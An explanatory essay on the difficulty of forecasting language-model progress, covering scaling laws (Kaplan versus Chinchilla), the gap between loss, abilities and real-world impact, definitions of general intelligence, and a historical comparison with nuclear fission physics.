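# Why the limits of large language models are hard to predict, and what that means for policy

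## What is being predicted when people ask how far language models will go?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, as do newer "agents" that write software or carry out tasks on a computer. For years developers improved the models mainly by scaling them up, which meant making them bigger and training them on more text with more computing power. Some of the resulting abilities surprised the developers. How much further the models can improve now matters a great deal to the companies that pay for them and the governments that regulate them, but no established theory predicts it.

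The question of how far language models will go includes at least four separate questions: how large future models will be, how accurately they will predict text, what they will be able to do, and how they will affect the world. Researchers know a good deal about some of these and very little about others because of how developers build the models.

### How a language model works

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Given "apples grow on", a well-trained model assigns a high probability to "trees" and a tiny one to "Tuesday". To produce an answer, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next token.

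The calculation takes place in a neural network, a mathematical function with many layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, which is a number that training can change. These numbers are the model's parameters, often called weights, and a model's size is the number of parameters it has. Large models have billions or trillions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, notes that most leading models share one network design, the transformer. Its "attention" mechanism gives more influence to the parts of the input that matter most for interpreting the rest. The name "language model" has become a little too narrow. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any large transformer-based model that processes language, computer code, images or commands to other software.

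CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that a language model's parameters start out as random numbers. Training then adjusts them using an enormous collection of text. At each position in the text, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, works out how a small change in each parameter would alter the error, and shifts all the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of tokens, the parameters still look like random numbers to anyone who inspects them, yet the model may be able to write stories or computer programs. Developers don't write facts or grammar into the network by hand or work from a design that lists its abilities, so they find out what a new model can do by testing it.

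The size of the error is called the loss. If the model gave the correct next token a probability *p*, the loss on that token is −ln *p*. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.61, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. Averaging the loss over a large body of text gives a single score, and lower is better. The score cannot reach zero, because many sentences have several reasonable continuations and no predictor could know which one the writer chose. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) calls this remainder the "irreducible" loss inherent in language.

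### Training compute

Developers measure the effort that goes into training by counting arithmetic operations, which they abbreviate as FLOP. The total is the training compute, and a short rule gives a good estimate of it:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* notes that the factor of six covers a forward and a backward pass through the network. The forward pass, which produces a prediction, takes about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which calculates how each parameter contributed to the error, takes about four.

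For a model with 100 billion parameters and a training text of 10 trillion tokens, the rule gives 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, operations. One advanced AI chip, running at a peak speed of roughly a thousand trillion operations per second, would need about 190 years. Ten thousand of them at full speed would need about a week. Actual training runs take longer, since chips seldom reach their peak speed and the largest models need more operations than this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the usual duration at weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

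A "bigger" model can mean one with more parameters or one trained with more compute. Under the rule, a developer with a fixed amount of compute who doubles the number of parameters has to halve the number of tokens. Two models can therefore have the same training compute and very different numbers of parameters.

### What happens after the first training

Next-token training, or pre-training, produces a base model, which continues text fluently but has no particular tendency to answer questions or follow instructions. Developers add that tendency in post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model further on examples of the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning, they let the model produce outputs and reward the good ones. Human raters sometimes judge the outputs, but in mathematics and programming, software can often check whether a calculation is right or a program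 passes its tests.

Running a finished model also takes computing power, called inference compute. Developers have found that using more of it can improve the answers. They train "reasoning" models to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before giving a final answer. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, according to the forward part of the rule above. For the model with 100 billion parameters, a 200-token answer therefore takes around 4 × 10¹³ operations, and an answer that follows 20,000 tokens of reasoning takes around a hundred times as many.

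The gain from reasoning can be large. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that, on three tests of science and mathematics, a model without reasoning would have needed about ten times more training compute to match a reasoning model of similar scale. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. Answers in these subjects are easy to check, and the figure may not hold for others, such as legal advice or management.

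Two further techniques weaken the link between a model's size and its usefulness. The first is the harness, which Van Duijn and colleagues describe as ordinary computer code that surrounds a model, calls it repeatedly, and connects it to tools such as a web browser. An agent is a model plus a harness, and a better harness can make the same model more useful. The second is distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. The smaller model acquires some of the stronger one's abilities at a fraction of the cost. Distillation alone cannot advance the most capable models, because it needs a stronger model to copy.

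Until recently, most progress came from larger training runs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used. A forecast based only on the size of future models will miss these gains.

### Four questions in one

A future model's loss depends partly on its size, its abilities partly on its loss, and its effects partly on its abilities. The evidence is much better for some parts of this chain than for others.

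**How large can developers make the models?** This depends mostly on money, chips, electricity and text. CSET treats the scale at which companies will train next year as a question of economics rather than science. Short-run predictions can be reasonably good because anyone can work out what a given training run requires, but predictions several years ahead are poor because nobody can be sure what companies will be willing and able to pay for by then.

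**How low will the loss go?** Researchers know the most about this question. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gave formulas that relate loss to parameters, data and compute, and CSET describes the improvement as smooth and predictable. A developer can use such formulas to estimate a planned model's loss before paying to train it.

**What will the models be able to do?** Less is known about this question. Models with a lower loss tend to be better at many tasks, so the general direction is clear, but CSET notes that progress on individual tasks is much less even. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a model might lower it by getting slightly better at punctuation, chemistry and dialogue. We couldn't tell from the average alone whether the model could now plan an experiment.

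Researchers measure what language models can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One of them, GPQA, consists of graduate-level science questions meant to require several steps of reasoning. According to R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index*, human experts scored 81.2% on it, and the best model reached 93% in 2025. But a benchmark can only score a model that has already been trained.

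Researchers know least about what effects language models will have. CSET warns that real-world impact may be even harder to predict than benchmark results. Even measuring it is slow. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, tested whether language models helped people plan attacks with biological weapons. Teams with and without access to a model spent hundreds of hours writing plans, which the researchers then scored. The models of that time did not seem to help, but the result came almost a year after the release of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.

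Medicine offers another example. R&D World reports on a review of more than 500 clinical AI studies, in which nearly half relied on exam-style questions and only 5% used real clinical data. A high score on a medical exam is evidence of an ability, but it is little evidence that hospital patients will recover sooner. The exam may not resemble doctors' work, and recovery also depends on how doctors use the system and what they do when it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that systems often do well in controlled tests and less well in practice. There is a similar lag in the economy as a whole. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, reports that an expert panel at Stanford could not yet find AI's economic impact in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns.

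Many arguments about the future of AI go wrong by drawing conclusions about abilities or economic effects directly from evidence about training. People who cite steadily falling loss as proof that AI will transform the economy are assuming that lower loss will bring the necessary abilities and that those abilities will have large economic effects. It is also a mistake to conclude from a shortage of training text that progress is over, because post-training and inference compute can raise a model's abilities without more text from the web.

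### Artificial general intelligence

Much of the public debate is about a particular endpoint, artificial general intelligence (AGI). The idea is older than the term. *Ways to think about AGI*, a 2024 essay by the technology analyst Benedict Evans, begins with a story his grandfather published in 1946, in which one home computer on a worldwide network starts giving helpful answers to any request, including requests for an undetectable poison.

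There is still no agreed definition of what is being predicted. Some people mean a system that matches humans at nearly every mental task. Others mean one that could do most paid work, which is a different standard because jobs involve responsibility, physical presence and dealing with colleagues. Still others care more about how quickly a system can learn something new than about what it can already do.

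This makes "will it reach AGI?" a harder question than "will it pass this test?". For GPQA, the tasks, the scoring and the human comparison were all set beforehand. Forecasters could be wrong about when a model would pass 81.2%, but there was little to argue about once one did. To forecast AGI, they have to choose a definition, decide what evidence would satisfy it, and then predict the results, so two people who agree about every future test score could still give dates decades apart.

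The uneven abilities of current models make the choice of definition matter more. R&D World notes that in the same set of results in which models beat experts on graduate science, the best model read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, against 90.1% for humans. Such a system might look superhuman if its scores were averaged over many tasks, but it would fail a definition that requires competence at everything an ordinary adult can do. Newer models may well learn to read clocks reliably, but that would settle the matter only for people whose definition depended on that skill.

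Whether a model will do well on a narrow test is easier to settle than whether it will be generally intelligent, but the answer is correspondingly less useful to someone interested in the broader question. If the test's questions have leaked into the training data, a high score may also partly reflect memory.

### Where the question stands in late 2026

The companies that build the largest models expect further gains and are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in the infrastructure to train and run those models. Most experts also expect AI to keep improving, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, although the OECD scenarios it presents for 2030 range from stagnation to acceleration. *The AI World Order, and India's place in it*, the newspaper Mint's summary of the 2026 AI Index from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, states outright that AI is accelerating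 and shows no plateau.

Yet in November 2026 the panel of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), the same panel that could not find the economic impact, concluded that scaling was running into limits of data and compute. The two Stanford assessments are compatible, because Mint's summary mainly covers what models can do, while the AI100 panel described the supply of inputs. The panel also saw the frontier moving toward reasoning and inference compute. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports that the panel still expects the next five years to bring as many surprises as the last five if the current pace continues.

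## What did physicists know about fission that no one knows about intelligence?

In May 2024 Evans argued that nobody could say whether language models would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), because nobody has a coherent model of general intelligence. Researchers can't explain why people seem to have more of it than dogs, or how either differs from crows and octopuses. They also don't know why language models work as well as they do, so they can't calculate how much better the models could become. Evans therefore considered experts' forecasts to be intuition, and thought that averaging them in a survey would not produce knowledge. He did not claim that AGI was impossible, and he knew of no law of physics that ruled it out.

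People who worry about AGI often compare it to nuclear fission. Evans objected that this comparison implies we know what to expect, and we don't. He preferred to compare AI with the Apollo programme, whose engineers had theories of gravity and rockets. Isaac Newton could in principle have checked their plans. They knew how far away the Moon was, how much thrust they needed, and what would happen if they made a rocket 25% bigger.

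The rocket equation shows how much an engineer can get from such a theory:

Δv = v × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here Δv is the speed the rocket gains, v is the speed of its exhaust, and m₀ and m₁ are its masses before and after the engine burns. To leave Earth orbit for the Moon, an Apollo spacecraft had to gain about 3.1 kilometres per second, and its exhaust left the engine at about 4.1 kilometres per second. Its mass before the burn therefore had to be about 2.1 times its mass afterwards. Years before anyone built the rocket, an engineer could work out that propellant had to make up a little over half of the mass in orbit.

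Developers of language models have formulas for loss, but none for the distance between a model and general intelligence. Evans compared this to watching a rocket go up without knowing how far away the Moon is. He added that nobody can plot people and ChatGPT on a chart and extend the line to where they meet. Such a chart is possible for individual tests such as GPQA, but not for general intelligence, which has no agreed scale.

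### What the theory of fission supplied

When a nucleus of uranium-235 absorbs a neutron, it can split, releasing energy and usually two or three more neutrons. Some of these neutrons split other nuclei. Others escape through the surface of the metal or end up in nuclei that don't split. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If k is 0.9, a thousand fissions cause 900 more, those cause 810, and the reaction eventually dies out. If k is 1, the reaction continues at a steady rate, and if k is above 1, it grows exponentially.

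A large lump of uranium has less surface for its volume than a small one, so a smaller share of its neutrons escapes and k is higher. The critical mass is the amount of material at which k reaches 1, for a given shape, density and surroundings.

Exponential growth is very fast on this scale. A kilogram of uranium-235 contains about 2.6 × 10²⁴ nuclei. If each fission causes two more, the number doubles with every generation, and about 81 doublings are enough to split them all. Reed (2017), in *Revisiting The Los Alamos Primer*, gives the average time between a neutron's release and the next fission as about ten billionths of a second, so the 81 doublings take less than a microsecond. Ten doublings before the end, only about a thousandth of the nuclei have split. (In a real bomb the metal heats up and flies apart long before the reaction is complete. The Hiroshima bomb had an efficiency of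 about 2%.)

Physicists could also calculate the critical mass. In April 1943 Robert Serber gave a series of lectures to the scientists arriving at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. He derived a formula for the critical radius of a sphere:

R = π × √( λ_f × λ_t / 3(ν − 1) )

Here ν is the average number of neutrons released per fission, λ_f is the average distance a neutron travels before causing a fission, and λ_t is the much shorter average distance it travels before it either scatters or causes a fission. With the modern values that Reed lists (2.6 neutrons, 17 cm and 3.5 cm), the radius comes to 11 cm and the mass to 106 kg. That mass is about twice the true figure because Serber simplified the way neutrons leak from the surface. A more careful treatment of the surface gives 45 kg.

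Published values for the real critical mass vary by a few kilograms. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, a history by the Los Alamos physicist Mark Chadwick (2021), gives 46 kg for a sphere of pure uranium-235, while Reed gives 52 kg. Purity explains part of the spread. One often-cited figure, 49 kg, is for uranium that is 93.71% uranium-235, according to *An elementary method to determine the critical mass of a sphere* (2025).

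Enrico Fermi used the same theory to build the first nuclear reactor, Chicago Pile-1, in late 1942. His team stacked graphite blocks and uranium in layers, with cadmium rods to absorb neutrons. As the pile grew, they measured the neutron activity inside it and plotted a quantity that would fall to zero when the pile became critical. The trend predicted that this would happen at about the 56th layer, and they stopped building after the 57th.

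The next day, 2 December, Fermi had the last rod pulled out another twelve inches and said that this time the radioactivity would climb without levelling off. It doubled about every two minutes for 28 minutes, increasing about 16,000-fold, before he shut the reactor down. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an essay on the website If Anyone Builds It, puts k at about 1.0006 during this run. The site accompanies a book whose authors want to halt development of more powerful AI, and they tell the story to show how much Fermi understood.

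He understood, for example, why the growth was so slow. About 0.65% of the neutrons from fission emerge seconds or minutes late. While k stays below roughly 1.0065, the reaction needs these delayed neutrons to grow, so people have time to push a rod back in. Above that value, it can grow without them, much too fast for anyone to react. Fermi therefore knew at what point the pile would start working and how far beyond that it would become dangerous.

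### Where the theory went wrong

Nuclear physicists made some large mistakes. In early 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, estimated the critical mass of uranium-235 at about 600 grams. *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020) describes the two men as stunned by the figure. Their estimate was too low by a factor of more than 75.

Chadwick traces the error to a single input, the fission cross section. A cross section, measured in barns, is the effective target area that a nucleus presents to a passing neutron. Frisch and Peierls used 10 barns for uranium-235, but the best modern value is about 1.2. They seem to have relied on a measurement from Paris that covered every kind of collision between neutrons and natural uranium, including those that cause no fission.

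We can check this explanation with the formula that Los Alamos used later. With the numbers from the 1940 memorandum, it gives a critical mass of 0.44 kg. If we change only the fission cross section to its modern value, the answer rises to nearly 70 kg. That is somewhat too high because other inputs were also wrong, but the error in the cross section explains why the memorandum's estimate was far too small.

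A 1939 American measurement implied a fission cross section of only about 0.4 barns. James Chadwick, Britain's leading nuclear physicist, suspected that this was too low and set up experiments in Liverpool to find the real value. In 1941 a British committee estimated that the critical mass was most likely 9 kg, with a pessimistic estimate of 43 kg. Later that year an American committee gave a range of 2 to 100 kg, and in 1943 J. Robert Oppenheimer gave a figure of 60 kg at Los Alamos. By 1945, laboratory measurements had often reduced the uncertainty in the underlying constants to between 5% and 10%.

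Some of the accuracy was luck. Mark Chadwick notes that early wartime estimates came close to the final ones because the value used for the fission cross section was too high and the value for the neutrons released per fission was too low, and the two errors offset each other. Frisch and Peierls were probably also lucky in their estimate of the bomb's power, since their critical mass was so wrong. Their estimate, equivalent to 10,000 tons of TNT, was within about a factor of two of the yields of both bombs used in the war, according to *Comparison between historic nuclear explosion yield formulas* (2021).

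Ernest Rutherford had made a different mistake in 1933, when he dismissed power from the transformation of atoms as "moonshine". An essay in UnHerd explains that he had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them, but so few protons hit their targets that the experiment used far more energy than it released. He was right about that reaction, but it was a poor guide to nuclear energy in general, because a reaction that released new neutrons could keep itself going without a beam. Leo Szilard thought of such a chain reaction the day after Rutherford's speech, although nobody found a suitable one until fission was discovered five years later. More careful measurements of the proton reaction would not have exposed Rutherford's error, because the missing quantity, ν, was a property of fission, which nobody had yet observed.

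Something similar happened with the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The usual figures put the explosion at 15 million tons of TNT, two and a half times the predicted 6 million, though If Anyone Builds It says three times. Fast neutrons split lithium-7, one of two forms of lithium in the fuel, and produced tritium, which added to the fusion reaction. The designers had treated lithium-7 as inert, and the reaction they left out of their calculation had severe effects on people living downwind.

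Measuring a missing number could also rule out a design before anyone tested it. Los Alamos originally planned to make a plutonium bomb by firing one piece of metal into another, which would take about 100 microseconds. In the summer of 1944 its scientists found that plutonium from reactors contained plutonium-240, which splits spontaneously nearly half a million times per second per kilogram. Reed calculates that if even 1% of the 6 kg of plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb were plutonium-240, it would release about seven stray neutrons while the pieces were coming together, and any one of them could start the reaction too early. The laboratory abandoned the gun design for plutonium and reorganized around implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze the metal much faster.

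Physicists could find the causes of these errors because their equations listed the quantities that mattered. When a prediction failed, they could check each cross section or neutron count in a separate experiment, or look for a reaction they had left out. If a forecaster says a future language model won't be able to plan an experiment, and it then does so easily, there is no equivalent list to check. The forecaster may have misjudged the training data, the size of the model, the harness or the difficulty of the task, and there is no equation for how much each contributes.

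### Could a bomb set fire to the atmosphere?

A theory can also be useful when some of its constants are unknown. At a 1942 meeting in Berkeley, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, and that the energy released might spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who later headed the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated that the chance of this was very low. The best-known written version of the calculation, by Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, dates from 1946, a year after the first test.

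*Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains how the calculation worked. A fusion reaction could spread through the air only if it heated the air faster than the air lost energy by radiation. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Teller and his colleagues used the geometrical size of the nucleus as a deliberately high estimate. They also assumed the reaction products that would release the most useful energy. Then they divided the rate of energy loss by the rate of energy production at each temperature and called the result the safety factor. It stayed above 1 throughout, so the reaction would die out. Physicists at Oak Ridge measured the fusion rate in the 1950s and found that it was lower than Teller's group had assumed.

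In an interview with Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe agreed that he had been completely certain the atmosphere would not ignite, and said his only worry at the first test was a part he had helped design. The 1946 report was more cautious. The historian Alex Wellerstein notes on his blog, Nuclear Secrecy, that its final page allows for a "distant possibility" that the atmosphere could burn in some more complicated way, and recommends further work because the argument was complex and experiments were lacking.

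That caution was reasonable, because a bound of this kind covers only the processes that physicists have thought of, and eight years later the designers of Castle Bravo overlooked one. But the atmospheric calculation had a much larger margin for error than a prediction of a bomb's exact power, and later physicists could extend it. According to Wellerstein, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated in 1979 that igniting the oceans would take twenty times more deuterium than seawater contains and a bomb equivalent to 20 trillion tons of TNT.

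No comparable calculation exists for language models. It would require a worst-case value for what a model could do with a given amount of training compute, like the one Teller's group had for nitrogen, and nobody knows how to derive that value.

### What would a theory of intelligence need?

A theory that did for intelligence what physics did for fission would need at least four things. It would need a measurable quantity, like k, and an equation that relates this quantity to things developers control, such as parameters and data. The equation would need constants that researchers can establish by separate experiments. Finally, the theory would need a threshold at which the system's behaviour changes. For fission, the threshold follows from the meaning of k. But "human-level" intelligence is a comparison people chose, and as far as anyone knows, nothing special need happen when a machine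 reaches it.

Several researchers have tried to supply the quantity. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure they called universal intelligence. They imagine an agent, which could be a person or a program, in every possible environment that a computer could simulate. In each one it receives rewards for doing well. Its intelligence is a weighted sum of its results:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

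Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simpler environments get more weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe counts about a thousand times as much as one that takes 20.

The definition is precise and applies to any agent, but nobody can calculate its value because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. K also depends on the programming language, so choosing a different language can change which of two agents scores higher. Researchers can approximate the measure by testing agents on a sample of environments, but the result depends on the sample. Even an exact score for today's models would not let us predict the score of a model with ten times as many parameters.

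François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can bring a system to almost any level of skill at one task with enough practice or built-in knowledge. If one program needs a hundred matches to learn a game and another needs ten million to reach the same rating, Chollet would call the first more intelligent. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience and the difficulty of applying them to new situations.

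This is closer to what many people mean by general intelligence, and it explains why a high exam score can mislead. But it is hard to measure. Chollet's formal version uses shortest-program lengths too, so nobody can compute it exactly. For a language model, someone would also have to work out how much of the experience in trillions of training tokens was relevant to each task. Chollet's practical substitute was ARC, a set of visual puzzles that each come with a few worked examples. ARC scores are useful for comparing systems, but no known equation links them to training compute, and they have no threshold like k = 1.

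Both definitions therefore make the question clearer without making the answer predictable. Evans's claim that there is no coherent model of general intelligence is right if a model has to produce forecasts, but too sweeping if it means that nobody has defined the term carefully.

### Is fission a fair comparison?

Evans compares AI with fission after physicists understood it. The UnHerd essay instead compares AI with atomic power in the early 1930s, when Rutherford called it moonshine and his former collaborator Frederick Soddy had long believed in it. An educated outsider could find an eminent physicist to support either view, much as people today can cite AI pioneers who fear human extinction or one who calls the idea preposterous.

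Physicists went from open disagreement to a detailed theory of fission in less than a decade, and AI researchers might do the same. This is a good objection to any claim that AI is uniquely unpredictable. But even in 1933, physicists could use the masses of different nuclei to calculate how much energy a given nuclear reaction would release, although they did not know how to make reactions sustain themselves. AI developers already have a method that works, but they don't know how much they can gain from it.

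The comparison also doesn't tell us how worried to be. Writers who start from much the same ignorance disagree about what to assume when the theory is missing. The UnHerd article argues that serious uncertainty about a technology that might destroy the world is a reason for fear. *If Anyone Builds It* goes further and treats ignorance of where the danger lies as a reason to stop. Evans expects AI to become ordinary software and more automation by default.

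In another popular nuclear analogy, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others have suggested that AI could have something like a critical mass. Once a system is good enough at AI research, it would improve itself, the improved system would make further improvements, and the process would run faster than people can follow. The comparison is with how a single pile of nuclear material behaves as someone adds to it. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, warns against confusing this with the sudden arrival of nuclear weapons. In 1940 no explosive was twice as effective as TNT, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective. That jump came from replacing chemical energy with nuclear energy, and she sees no obvious equivalent in AI.

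Evans's argument is about what we know, whereas the critical-mass argument is about how AI would behave, so someone can accept either without the other. To test the critical-mass argument, researchers would need something like k for AI research, the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. This number might be above 1 for a while and then fall, because ideas, unlike neutrons, aren't interchangeable, and the easiest ones may come first.

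Finally, inventors have often succeeded without a theory. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot showed in 1824 that the temperatures of an engine's hot and cold parts limit its efficiency. Evans mentions a version of this point, the view that AI is in its empirical stage, as physics was in Galileo's time, before Newton. History supports that view of progress, but it gives less reason to think that people can forecast limits without a theory. For a hundred years, the people who built and improved steam engines had no way of knowing that, in modern terms, an engine that takes in steam at 100 °C and releases its heat at 20 °C can turn at most 21% of that heat into work.

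The Wright brothers were in between these two situations. Before their flight in 1903 they had no complete theory of lift, but they had measured the lift of many small wings in a homemade wind tunnel and used the results to design a full-sized aeroplane. Their tables worked well for wings and speeds similar to those they had tested, but gave no indication that air behaves very differently near the speed of sound.

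## How well do scaling laws predict training loss?

Developers of language models experiment at a small scale first, much as the Wright brothers tested small wings in a wind tunnel. They train many small models, measure the loss of each one, and fit a formula to the results. They use this formula, called a scaling law, to estimate the loss of a model that is too expensive to train more than once. The estimates are often good for models not much larger than the ones in the experiments, but they become less reliable as the models get larger. In the early 2020s, two research groups used scaling laws and reached contradictory conclusions about how to build a large model.

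### The formula

At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models. The smallest had 70 million parameters and the largest more than 16 billion, and each learned from between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. The researchers described the final losses with a formula that has since become the standard one:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

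Here L is the loss, and N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as before. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for an ideal predictor. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, since even a perfectly trained transformer with N parameters predicts less well than the ideal. The term B/D^β is the extra loss from training for a limited time on a limited amount of text. The exponents α and β set how fast these two terms shrink as N and D grow.

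The values of the five constants come from a computer search for the best match between the formula and the measured losses, rather than from theory. The search can settle on a poor answer if it starts from the wrong values, so the original procedure, as described in *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), starts it from 4,500 different combinations and keeps the best result. Hoffmann and colleagues obtained E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

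### A worked example

Chinchilla, a model that DeepMind trained to test its conclusions, has 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

By this estimate, the limited amount of training text added about twice as much to Chinchilla's loss as the model's limited size did. An infinitely large model trained on the same text would still have a loss of 1.85.

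Suppose the developers had ten times as much compute. Compute is about 6 × N × D, so they could multiply both N and D by the square root of ten, or about 3.16. The new model would have 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion training tokens, and its predicted loss would be 1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118, or about 1.86.

This change would raise the average probability the model gives the correct next token from 14.4% to about 15.5% (a geometric average, which is what the loss measures). The ideal predictor would average only 18.5%, so the larger model would close about a quarter of the gap.

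We can write the same calculation for any amount of compute, C. If N and D both grow in proportion to the square root of C, then N^α grows as C^(α/2) and D^β as C^(β/2). The formula becomes:

L = E + A′/C^0.17 + B′/C^0.14

A′ and B′ are new constants. Each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the first extra term by about 32% and the second by about 28%. Two more tenfold increases would lower the loss from 1.86 to 1.81 and then to 1.78, with each increase reducing it by less than the one before.

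In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues refitted the formula in this example to 240 of DeepMind's data points and got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. With more decimal places, these constants give a predicted loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 1.92 with ten times the compute. Neither these nor the original constants apply directly to current models, whose developers use different text and divide it into different tokens.

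### How should developers divide their compute?

A developer can also use the formula to choose between a larger model and more text. With a fixed amount of compute, a model with 1% more parameters has to train on about 1% fewer tokens. The extra parameters lower the term A/N^α by about α percent, and the missing tokens raise B/D^β by about β percent. The best choice is the point where the gain and the loss cancel out:

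α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Together with C ≈ 6ND, this makes the best number of parameters proportional to C^a, where a = β/(α + β). If α and β are equal, a is 0.5, and developers should increase parameters and tokens at the same rate. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the exponents are nearly equal, so the best number of tokens per parameter hardly changes with compute.

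Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had reached a different answer in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They estimated that *a* was 0.73, so most of any extra compute should go into a larger model. A developer with ten times the compute would make the model about 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as much text.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a in three ways. First, they trained models of each size for several lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss for each amount of compute. Second, they fixed nine amounts of compute and varied the model's size within each one, which produced U-shaped loss curves with a clear minimum at the best size. Third, they calculated a from the fitted formula. The three estimates were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46.

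Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the advice by training a large model, Chinchilla. DeepMind had already built Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used about the same compute, but had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text. It predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large and varied collection of writing, and scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. Chinchilla's larger training set may also have included more of the test material, so they put more weight on benchmarks where this was less likely.

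This was a demanding test, because Chinchilla used almost 200 times as much compute as the largest of the nine fixed amounts. But it was only one comparison, and DeepMind had no similar pairs of models at intermediate sizes. The result is stronger evidence that Kaplan's advice was wrong than that the new formula was exactly right.

Developers wasted compute by training large models on too little data. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, while Hoffmann and colleagues' first method gives an optimum of 3.7 trillion for a model that size. Megatron-Turing NLG has 530 billion parameters but was trained on only 270 billion tokens, about half a token per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla.

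The refitted constants predict a loss of about 2.00 for Gopher, which a well-balanced model could have reached with roughly half of Gopher's training compute. A well-balanced model could have matched Megatron-Turing NLG's predicted loss with roughly a third of the compute its developers used. These estimates assume that all the developers had equally useful text. The oversized models also take more computation to run, with Gopher needing about four times as much per token as Chinchilla.

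Developers no longer treat 20 tokens per parameter as a target for every model. Van Duijn and colleagues explain that this ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but doesn't account for the cost of answering users afterwards. A company that expects many users may train a small model on far more text, which costs more in training but makes each answer cheaper.

### Why the two groups disagreed

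Both groups found smooth curves when they measured real models, but their advice differed. To find out why, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues carried out more than 900 training runs for *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), using models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. They started with a close imitation of Kaplan's method and changed one part at a time.

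| Method | Estimate of a |
|---|---|
| Imitation of Kaplan's method | 0.84–0.86 |
| Count the computation in the last layer | 0.70–0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to the length of training | 0.57 |
| Tune the settings for each model size, without decay | 0.50–0.52 |

The last layer of a language model turns the network's internal numbers into a probability for every possible token. This layer accounts for little of a large model's computation, but leaving it out of the count understated the computation used by Porian and colleagues' smallest models by about 90%.

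The warm-up is a period at the start of training when the program changes the parameters in small steps that gradually get larger. Kaplan's group used the same warm-up of about 1.6 billion tokens for all its models, which was more text than the smallest models needed for their whole training. These models therefore used too much text just to finish the warm-up, which made it look as if larger models needed relatively little more.

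Kaplan's group also used the same batch size throughout. This is the amount of text a model processes between changes to its parameters. The batches were so large that the small models finished training after only a few hundred changes. Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed a different setting, the rate at which the changes shrink towards the end of training, but Porian and colleagues found that this had little effect on *a*.

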